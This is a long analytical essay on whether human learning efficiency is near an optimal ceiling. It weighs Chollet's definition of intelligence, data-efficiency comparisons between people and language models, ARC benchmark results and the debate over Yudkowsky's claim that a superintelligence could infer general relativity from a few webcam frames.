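Nobody knows where humans would come on this scale. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Hutter also considers the opposite possibility, that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, and writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out". His reason is that dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans more intelligent than dogs, and there is no good argument that the series stops near us. Chollet has claimed that humans learn with near-optimal efficiency.

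That extrapolates from three kinds of animal, so it is weak evidence for a large gap. But the mathematics provides no evidence that the gap is small, because a formal maximum is equally consistent with machines that barely surpass people and machines that surpass people as far as people surpass worms. To show that a practical ceiling is near the human level, a skeptic would need evidence about particular tasks and about what real machines can learn with limited time and data.

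## Sample efficiency and capability

Chollet's claim that humans learn with near-optimal efficiency is the most direct argument for a ceiling near the human level. If it is true, no machine could learn much more from the same experience than a bright person does. But a machine can be given more experience than a person, so it could learn much less efficiently and still end up more capable.

### Intelligence as a rate of learning

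Chollet's 2019 paper begins by objecting that researchers measure progress in AI by comparing programs with people at particular tasks. We can safely infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have learned it with the same mind they use for everything else. The inference fails for a program, because its designers may have built in the knowledge or supplied far more practice than any human gets. Chollet writes that developers can "buy" any level of skill with unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data.

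That is why Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. The definition allows for what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far the task required it to generalise. In outline, the score for one task is

(skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks.

A learner can become more capable while this ratio gets worse. Suppose Ben, the slow but persistent chess player from the first section, reaches a skill of 50 after 5,000 games and 100 after 50,000. If prior knowledge is negligible and the difficulty stays the same, his ratio falls by four fifths as he goes from club player to champion.

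Chollet compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, The Decoder reports. A country that builds roads slowly can still end up with excellent roads. Chollet's formal scheme also separates intelligence from skill. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training procedure is the "intelligent system" and the finished network is a "skill program". But the network plays the game, so a low intelligence score for the training procedure does not rule out any level of play.

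### Taller towers and rounder balls

Chollet went further in a series of posts in March 2026, which the economics blog Noahpinion quotes at length in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* He wrote that people wrongly imagine intelligence as an unbounded quantity, like height, and talk about future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because improvements become marginal once the ball is nearly spherical.

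He conceded that smart individuals are not quite at the bound. He also expected machines to have other advantages, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thought that humans could mostly get these from external tools. His argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ratio at which a learner turns experience into skill.
2. That ratio has a maximum.
3. Smart humans are close to the maximum.
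4. Humans can get most of a machine's other advantages from tools.

Therefore machines will never be far ahead of humans who have good tools.

The second premise is reasonable for any given kind of task, since data contain limited information about the answer and no learner can extract more. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A perfect learner would need nine tenths as much experience as humans do if humans are at 90% of the maximum, but only a hundredth as much if they are at 1%. Comparing intelligence to a ball does not show which of these is closer to the truth.

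### Near-optimal at what?

Chollet's own 2019 paper lists tasks that human minds handle badly. Few people can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or plan well more than a few years ahead. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and cannot manage four. Chollet saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound.

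That seems to conflict with the 2026 posts. He may have changed his mind, or he may mean only that humans are near-optimal at the kinds of tasks they evolved for. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it leaves machines plenty of room to outperform humans on other tasks.

Alex Towell's April 2026 reply, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, argues that the ball is round only in the directions evolution tested. Towell relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which is as weak a basis here as in Chollet's 2017 essay. Chollet's list of tasks supports the point better. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) similarly expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, so a single measure of roundness would be misleading.

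There is little evidence that humans are near the bound, even for familiar tasks. Towell accepts that they are, and cites the human score of about 85% on Chollet's own puzzles, where AI systems had done much worse. But outscoring those systems cannot show how close humans are to the best possible learner.

Noahpinion suggests that humans may have nearly reached the maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgments. This would explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but only fairly smart when discussing where to have lunch. However, the best possible lunch recommendation is probably only slightly better than a good one, and much depends on taste, so Tao would seem ordinary on that topic even if the human mind were nowhere near a limit.

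### What a notebook can and cannot replace

People can hold only about seven items in working memory. Towell objects to the fourth premise, arguing that a notebook adds storage but does not let its owner think about more items at once. Someone who has written down 500 variables must still relate them a few at a time, and there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose seven of them. A pattern that depends on all 500 may not show up in any of those groups. Towell's example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on how its many parts affect one another, and researchers struggled for decades to predict it before AlphaFold.

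Towell overstates the limit. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. If the switches are set at random, knowing the positions of any seven doesn't help someone predict whether the lamp is on. But anyone with a pencil can go through the switches one by one, noting whether the number up so far is odd or even. By writing down intermediate results, a person with a small working memory can carry out any procedure, given enough time.

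But the notebook doesn't provide the idea for the procedure or make anyone think faster. At one step per second, a trillion-step calculation would take about 32,000 years.

A computer can do those steps quickly, so Chollet's external tools have to include computers. But AlphaFold is a computer program too. If it counts as a human tool, so might any future AI, and the fourth premise becomes true by definition without limiting what AI can do. If AlphaFold counts as a separate machine, it is already far ahead of unaided humans at an important task, predicting protein structures.

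### How much data people and machines use

Today's language models are poor learners compared with humans. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, which Patel rounds to 200 million tokens. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

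People also learn physical skills from much less data than machines do. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's previous 16 years of seeing and moving count as training. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots that have trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work.

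The million-fold figure probably overestimates the gap in sample efficiency, which compares how much data learners need to reach the same level. Some of a language model's extra data went into abilities that an 18-year-old never acquired, such as translating between dozens of languages, answering questions about virology and writing code in most programming languages. Driving is a fairer comparison, since both learners are trying to learn much the same skill, and the gap is still very large.

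#### Evolution

One reply is that humans had a head start, because evolution trained their brains for hundreds of millions of years. Patel answers that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is too small to contain a trained brain, so most of what a person knows must be stored in the connections between brain cells during their lifetime.

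This rules out the idea that babies are born with the equivalent of a trained model, but a few gigabytes is more than enough for a good inductive bias. The pattern-spotter's bias in the coin-tossing example can be stated in one sentence. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good measures of error for the brain to minimise. If so, humans learn efficiently because of something compact that engineers might also find.

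Patel also points out that the head start cannot explain why AI systems need so much data for each additional skill. AI developers hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, even for models already trained on much of the internet, whereas a person who has finished school does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

#### The senses

Another reply is that people learn from everything they see, hear and touch, not just from words. Patel estimates that including this information would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That would shrink the gap with language models to roughly a thousandfold, although any such figure depends on how many tokens a second of vision is counted as.

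But blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Most of the sensory stream therefore seems unnecessary for general intelligence. The evidence is not quite conclusive, since deaf people can still see and blind people can still hear. Helen Keller is a stronger example. She lost both senses at 19 months and became an author, though she still had touch and had seen and heard normally before then.

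### What an infinitely large model would save

Larger models also learn more from each token. Patel estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that the leading models have around 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, models might need to be only 20 times larger to learn as efficiently as people.

We can test this with the scaling-law formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, because it has separate terms for model size N and data D. The formula lets us calculate how much less data an infinitely large model would need to reach the same loss.

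1. The computation for training is roughly proportional to N × D. Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of it in the best way between model size and data. Making the model 1% larger and the data set 1% smaller then leaves the loss unchanged, to a close approximation. The size term falls by α% of its value and the data term rises by β% of its value, so α times the size term must equal β times the data term.
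2. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term. With the 2022 constants, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28, which makes it 0.82 times the data term.
3. An infinitely large model has a size term of zero. Its data term can be 1.82 times as large as before without raising the total loss.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so D can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

In general, the saving is

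(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, making a model larger can reduce the data it needs by a factor of at most about 7. Patel puts the figure at about 10. The constants A, B and E cancel out, so the limit is the same for small and large models, as long as the developer has divided the computation well between model size and data. A model 20 times larger, as the brain is in Patel's comparison, would need only 4 to 5 times less data.

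None of these figures comes close to a thousand, let alone a million. With β at 0.28, a thousandfold saving would require an α of about 0.05, far below either published estimate. Increasing model size alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap, even allowing for the uncertainty in these fits.

But the formula describes transformers trained in the usual way, and another kind of learner could have different constants. Patel concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve. This is a problem for the argument that machines will level off near the human level. Brains show that far more efficient learning is physically possible, so machine learning probably has a lot of room for improvement, even if humans are near the optimum.

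### More experience than a lifetime holds

An inefficient learner can compensate with more experience. Suppose a person's error rate on some task, in percent, is 1,000 divided by the square root of the number of cases studied. Suppose also that a machine improves the same way but needs 1,000 times as many cases to reach any given error rate.

| Learner | Cases studied | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
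| Person, early in a career | 10 thousand | 10% |
| Person, after a whole career | 1 million | 1% |
| Machine | 10 million | 10% |
| Machine | 1 billion | 1% |
| Machine | 100 billion | 0.1% |

The person always learns more efficiently, but the machine ends up making a tenth as many errors. It overtakes the person once it has studied more than 1,000 times as many cases as the person ever will.

A ceiling on efficiency means that any learner needs at least a certain number of cases to reach a given error rate. A learner can still study more cases, so its error rate can keep falling until it reaches the irreducible error. A machine's errors might level off sooner if its model were too simple, but a richer model could remove that limit.

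AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, became far stronger at Go than any human, although it needed far more games to learn than a person does. It started with the rules and no human games, and improved by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games.

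Inefficient learning can still be a weakness against opponents who adapt. OpenAI's system Five took 45,000 years of game time to learn the video game Dota 2, according to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022). Professional players learn the game in less than ten years. Five beat human players at first, but the humans could beat it after practising for a few days.

#### Learning once for every copy

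An AI system also has to learn a skill only once, because every copy of it then has the skill. If 10,000 people each spend 1,000 hours learning a programming language, they spend ten million hours in total. An AI system that needed a thousand times as much practice as one person would spend a million hours, a tenth of the human total.

Patel imagines a person with a learning disability who must read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Training that person would make no sense, because life is too short and one programmer can work on only one project at a time. An AI company can afford to train a model this way because it can spread the cost over billions of sessions. Noahpinion makes the related point that the birth rate limits the number of human minds, while anyone with enough money can build more data centres and run more AI agents in parallel.

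#### Capability without better efficiency

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability regardless of how much training it took. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours in February 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #157*. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

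Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, and thinks that models improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. As evidence, he points out that developers of open models were only about four months behind the leaders. They can copy data by collecting the leading models' answers, but they can't copy unpublished training methods that way. This evidence is indirect, since competitors may have discovered similar methods independently. If Patel is right, though, AI became able to do tasks many times longer while barely becoming more efficient at learning.

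### Where experience is scarce

A machine can make up for inefficient learning with more experience only where it can get that experience. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) observes that coding, mathematics and weather forecasting all have large amounts of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Curing cancer is harder for AI because results are slow and messy.

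Some tasks can supply far more experience than others in the same amount of time. If it takes a minute to write and test a short program, one computer can make more than 500,000 attempts in a year. A five-year drug trial produces one result, however fast the computer is. According to Patel, a common training method has a model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. A thousand drug trials with 300 patients each would need 300,000 patients, and each trial would still take five years.

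Sample efficiency also matters for tasks too unusual for anyone to pay for the training data. Developers can afford to hire experts in legal filings or in polishing Word documents because many customers want those tasks done. But some jobs, including software engineering according to Patel, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. A worker who can learn from two or three examples has an advantage in those jobs.

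Some bottlenecks have little to do with learning. The Korea Times cites a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein that Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Better physicists might have found a cheaper process, but somebody would still have had to build plants to run it.

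Scarce data therefore do limit capability, but only in the fields where data are scarce, and they limit humans there too. Doctors, for example, can learn only from drug trials that have been run. In such a field, the advantage goes to whoever learns more from the few results available. A person would easily beat a machine that started from nothing, but a trained model starts with skills it acquired from abundant data in other fields. How well it competes with a person depends on whether those skills help it learn quickly where data are scarce.

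### Learning on the spot

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure how well a system handles something new. A puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that Chollet believes people are born with, such as knowing that objects persist and how to count a few of them. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, requires solvers to combine several ideas. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small interactive worlds with no stated rules or goal, and its scores depend partly on how many actions the solver needs.

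AI systems improved at these tests much faster than the early results suggested.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | Winner of the annual competition | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | Winner of the annual competition | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, developer's own software | 99.9% |
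| ARC-AGI-3, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, developer's own software | 100% |

The scores of 0% come from The Decoder, and the competition results and GPT-6.2 Astra's score come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*. The 62.7% comes from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by ARC Prize, which organises the test and whose standard software lets a model keep notes as it works. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports the 99.9%, which Astra achieved with special software that rival developers could not use. The gap of 37 percentage points shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

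With that special software, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This means humans are not close to the best possible efficiency at exploring unfamiliar puzzles.

A defender of Chollet's claim could reply that the count leaves out all the data Astra had trained on beforehand. That is fair, because the 2019 definition divides skill by prior knowledge and experience, and by that measure Astra may still be much less efficient than a person. But anyone who says this must accept that a machine can learn very inefficiently during training and afterwards work out some new things faster than people do. Someone competing with the machine has to worry about how fast it learns now, however much training it needed to get there.

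Live Science also reports that the organisers caution that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed worlds that always respond in the same way to the same action. The puzzles also give immediate feedback, unlike cancer patients' responses to treatment. The results are good evidence that training on abundant data can produce a system that learns quickly, but only weak evidence about fields where feedback takes years.

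#### Attempts to learn from less

Some researchers are trying to make learning more efficient. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples in a puzzle, much as Solomonoff induction favours short explanations. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost a small fraction of a cent. Case and Danger compare this result with the top three scores in the 2025 competition, though those came from a separate, private set of puzzles. Combined with the winning neural system from 2025, AlexNot scored 31.53%.

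Some of AlexNot's efficiency comes from built-in hints about objects and patterns, which are prior knowledge under Chollet's definition, so it is unclear how far the approach would extend to tasks for which nobody knows the right hints. A competition later in the year had a winning score of 91.25%. According to Faisal, successful systems in that competition used symbolic reasoning and adapted to the puzzles while solving them.

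In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern (2024) proposes a different route, which is to train networks much larger than the data seem to require while making large adjustments at each step and discouraging complicated solutions. Gwern hopes that such a network would eventually switch from memorised answers to a more general rule. This resembles double descent, in which very large models generalise better than medium-sized ones, but Gwern presents it as speculation.

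Such work would matter even if machines never surpassed human efficiency. If the machine in the earlier table learned exactly as efficiently as the person, its error rate would be about 0.003% after 100 billion cases, compared with 1% for the person after a whole career.

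## How much can be inferred from little evidence

People may learn far less from their experience than the best possible learner would. Yudkowsky thinks the gap is enormous, and he illustrated it in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars all over the galaxy begin to flicker, and the flashes, which reach Earth once a second, form a message of 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. People have an average IQ of 140 and ten years to study the message before the next one arrives. They work out that it may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and they predict the fifth picture almost exactly. A decade on Earth is a fraction of a second for the aliens sending the pictures.

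In the story's moral, humans are the slow aliens and a superintelligence is the population of Earth. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's mechanics. (General relativity is Einstein's theory of 1915, in which gravity is the curvature of space and time.)

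### Counting evidence in bits

One bit of evidence doubles a hypothesis's odds against its rivals. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one word out of a million, because halving a million twenty times leaves about one. Similarly, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 1/2ᴷ needs about K bits of evidence to reach even odds, and ten more bits make it about a thousand times as probable as all its rivals together. In Solomonoff induction, K is the length in bits of the hypothesis written as a program. *That Alien Message* states that nobody can expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

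If general relativity takes a kilobyte (8,192 bits) to write down, each picture in the story contains 512 times as many bits as the theory. A webcam frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, contains about 22 million bits, or 2,700 times as many as the theory. By this count, a single frame has more than enough room for the evidence needed to identify the theory.

Yudkowsky also replies to the objection that finite data can support only so many conclusions. He agrees that there is a bound, but points out that a supernova's power is bounded too, and a flame-retardant suit still wouldn't protect anyone from it. This is a good answer to premise 3 of the skeptics' argument, which assumes that the bound is close to what humans already achieve.

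But the size of a file is only an upper limit on the evidence in it. The evidence that a frame provides for theory A over theory B, in bits, is

log₂(probability of the frame under A / probability of the frame under B)

If both theories give the frame the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the frame provides zero bits of evidence for one over the other, however many pixels it has. The story allows for this and for redundancy, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar and the third frame of a video is mostly predictable from the first two.

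The whole hypothesis would also take more than a kilobyte to write down. To predict pixels, a program must describe the camera, the apple, the light and the planet the apple falls towards, which probably takes far more bits than the law of gravity. A learner that prefers short programs might therefore choose a cruder law that needs less accompanying description.

### Machines that found physical laws

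A reader of the story asked for a proof of concept, and in 2009 an online discussion considered one candidate, a program written by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University. The program took measurements of moving objects such as pendulums and searched for equations describing quantities that stay constant, such as energy. It found the equations far faster than a person could have by hand.

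One critic in the discussion objected that people had already narrowed the search most of the way. They had chosen heavy pendulums, so that air resistance hardly mattered, supplied positions and velocities instead of video, and told the program to look for constants. The critic compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits that identify the right hypothesis, then being surprised when it finds the last one. Ninety bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of about 10²⁷, but a machine that already has 89 of them only has to choose between two.

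Yudkowsky agreed that the demonstration was mostly rigged and did not support his claim about superintelligence. The demonstration did show that a search among short equations can recover a physical law from a small data set if someone has first isolated the right quantities.

### What the webcam cannot see

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long rebuttal of the webcam passage. Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity a leading hypothesis, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely.

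titotal accepts that the first few frames would teach a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre shift more than markings near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the other. This is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. But the returns diminish quickly. Once it is clear that the apple accelerates at a constant rate, frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20.

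None of these frames shows why the apple accelerates. The ground might exert a constant force on everything. Objects might naturally accelerate unless something stops them, or they might have an unseen property, similar to electric charge, that makes them accelerate. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it, so a learner that prefers simple explanations would rank it below these rivals. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that several theories fit the data and the data give no way to choose between them.

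Even a learner that guessed that masses attract each other could not work out from webcam footage of a falling object how the attraction changes with distance. Over a one-metre fall, the Earth's pull grows by about 3 parts in 10 million if gravity follows an inverse-square law, and by nearly 5 if it follows an inverse-cube law. No webcam could detect either change.

Two apples falling side by side seem to be evidence against Newton's law of gravitation, since they don't visibly move towards each other. If each apple weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is roughly a tenth of this, because it leaves out a division by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century,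 but he used a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

General relativity is much harder to detect. For a fall from a height h, its correction to Newton's prediction is, as a fraction of the whole, of the order of

gh/c²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For one metre this is 9.8 divided by 9 × 10¹⁶, or about 1 part in 10¹⁶. The two theories would place the apple less than a tenth of a proton's width apart.

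Suppose, generously, that the camera can locate the apple to within a hundredth of a millimetre, with purely random errors. One measurement would then provide about 10⁻²² bits of evidence for choosing between Newton's theory and Einstein's. Collecting one bit would take about 10²² measurements, or more than ten trillion years at 30 frames per second. The frame holds 22 million bits of data, but almost none of them are relevant to that choice.

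The observations that separated general relativity from Newton's theory came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) As titotal points out, a superintelligence could not learn these facts from the webcam unless astronomical data happened to be in the background.

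titotal's last argument involves a trick. The rebuttal asks its readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer-generated, by software that included neither theory of gravity. An AI could not rule out that it was looking at a simulation, and the makers of a simulated apple would have no reason to program general relativity. This is less convincing than the rest, since whoever modelled the apple had presumably seen real ones, and the picture would still contain traces of the real world.

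titotal does not deny that an AI could discover physical laws much faster than people did if it had the same observations, or that a real AI would have far more to go on than two frames.

### Considering a theory and confirming it

Some of titotal's readers replied that a real video contains much more than a falling apple, including shadows, coloured fringes and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. A superintelligence might use these to work out the laws of light, and go from there to relativity. Einstein also started from the theory of light. But a webcam records light in only three broad colour bands, too coarse to reveal a spectrum. It is also far too slow to show that light takes time to travel. Light crosses a metre in about three billionths of a second, and the gap between frames is ten million times longer.

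Another reply is that an ideal reasoner could simulate every simple universe and see which ones contain apples. Atoms would not be stable under classical physics, so the existence of an apple is evidence for a different physics. This is true in principle, but the evidence points to quantum mechanics more than to general relativity, and no physical machine could run the simulations.

The reply closest to Yudkowsky's wording is that the superintelligence in the passage only considers general relativity and doesn't necessarily believe it. titotal anticipates this reply and answers that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations too. The weaker claim, that the theory would be considered, is trivially true for Solomonoff induction, which gives every computable theory some probability before the first frame arrives. A real machine can examine only a limited number of theories, so what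 matters is how high it would rank general relativity.

Suppose that "things accelerate downwards at a constant rate" is 300 bits shorter as a program than general relativity. If both theories fit every frame of the falling apple equally well, general relativity stays about 10⁹⁰ times less probable, and a machine that tried theories in order of probability would never reach it. A machine might find it early by exploring geometry for its own sake, as Bernhard Riemann did decades before Einstein needed the results. The idea would then come from mathematics, with very little drawn from the apple.

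It is unclear how much longer general relativity is. A machine that already knew the mathematics of curved spaces could write Einstein's equation in a few symbols. In a later exchange, titotal conceded that general relativity might count as the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about physics. That is a lot to know, since Einstein could draw on centuries of careful measurement. An early commenter at Overcoming Bias made a related point, that the people in the story can decode the pictures because their minds developed in a world full of other things to learn from.

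titotal is right about the three frames. For the question of whether gravity follows Newton or Einstein, they impose a ceiling on every learner, and a superintelligence would be no better placed than a physicist. But this ceiling comes from how little the video shows, so it is no reason to expect a similar one where the evidence is rich.

### Training a model on the past

The written evidence Einstein had still exists, so researchers can give much of it to a machine. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it would discover general relativity, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a protocol. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and the system would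 receive only what people knew before that breakthrough.

Such tests are appealing because they could show whether an idea is new to the machine. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that when nobody outside a company can search a model's training data, nobody can check a claim that the model discovered something.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens. Hla described experimental results to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it a version of Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. If a closed lift accelerates upwards through empty space, objects that a passenger drops will seem to fall, just as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable,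 which is now called the equivalence principle. (titotal's accelerating spaceship is the same idea, there presented as a rival to Newton's theory.)

The model once generated the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to light quanta. 张 reports that it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because the lift experiment already contains much of Einstein's insight. The critic in the 2009 discussion could have made the same complaint about 89 of the 90 bits.

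*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1931. As one test, the researchers measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

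They also gave talkie a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write others. With 100 attempts at each problem, it got some right. According to highload.tech's *Вінтажний чат-бот*, the correct programs were all very simple, such as single lines or small changes to the examples. That is a long way from discovering relativity, but still notable for a model that had supposedly never read about a digital computer.

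Talkie's training data was supposed to contain nothing from after 1930, but some later text got in. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains how this happens. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, a library may record the wrong date, or an editor may have added footnotes. The developers used a program to filter out such text, but talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. They also used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers during its later training, which could have introduced modern ideas too.

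A very small leak of modern text could spoil an Einstein test. The training data for talkie contain 260 billion tokens. If one token in a million were modern text that the filter missed, the data would include 260,000 modern tokens, enough for a textbook on relativity.

#### What small models can show

If a model trained on clean data did find general relativity, its small size would make the result more impressive. Failure would be much harder to interpret. With the 2022 constants of the scaling formula, Hla's model would be 0.76 nats per token above the floor and talkie 0.41, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla, which is itself several years old. These figures are rough because the constants come from modern text, and they probably understate talkie's distance from the floor, since scanning errors in old documents make its data less useful. In one comparison that The Decoder describes, training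 on ordinary machine-read scans gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions.

Levine and colleagues have a good way to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its training text's date. They train a modern twin, which has the same design as the historical model but is trained on web text. If the twin cannot follow an argument about relativity even after training on text about the subject, it is no surprise that the historical model failed to invent the theory.

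What a model infers also depends on its training task. Hardly anyone in 1900 would have written that gravity is curved spacetime, so a model trained to predict the text of the time is unlikely to propose it. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who imagines training an AI on everything the ancient Greeks knew and then asking it how to land on the Moon. He expects it to answer that the Moon is a god. A model could give the typical answer of its period even if further training on solving problems would let it find a better one.

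Failing the test would not mean that a machine was below the human level. Thousands of physicists had access to much the same evidence as Einstein, and almost all of them would have failed it.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Even when the data are plentiful and clean, a model can predict them well without finding the law behind them. In a 2025 study, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues examined a model trained on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model predicted the orbits well, but when the researchers tried to recover a law of gravity from it, they got different laws for different systems, all of them wrong, as 张 recounts. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that models formed a realistic picture of the system in the team's simplest test cases, but that this ability faded quickly as the cases became more complex.

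A program can predict accurately without explaining what it predicts. Suppose a program predicts that the Earth will move tomorrow in the same direction and by the same distance as it did today. Its error is only about 0.03% of the distance to the Sun, but it contains no masses or forces, so it cannot predict what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* compares the orbit model with Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' paths accurately before Newton explained them.

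The orbit model had ample evidence for Newton's law in its many clean orbits, whereas the webcam's three frames of an apple do not contain the evidence for general relativity. The model failed because it lacked the right inductive bias, since nothing in its training rewarded it for using one short equation everywhere. Schmidt and Lipson's program favored short equations, and it recovered physical laws from much less data. The orbit study is therefore good evidence that low loss does not guarantee understanding, but it does not show a limit on learners in general.

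### Whether language models can "jump"

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models lack a kind of reasoning that Einstein needed. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds, which rain can illustrate:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain makes streets wet and it is raining, so the street will be wet.
- Induction finds a rule in many cases. The street has been wet after every shower, so rain makes streets wet.
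- Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. The street is wet this morning, so perhaps it rained overnight.

Zahavy thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but neither could have given Einstein the principles he started from. Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement, and astronomers blamed its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A machine that learned by reducing its prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have supplied the new principles either, because it has to start from principles it is given.

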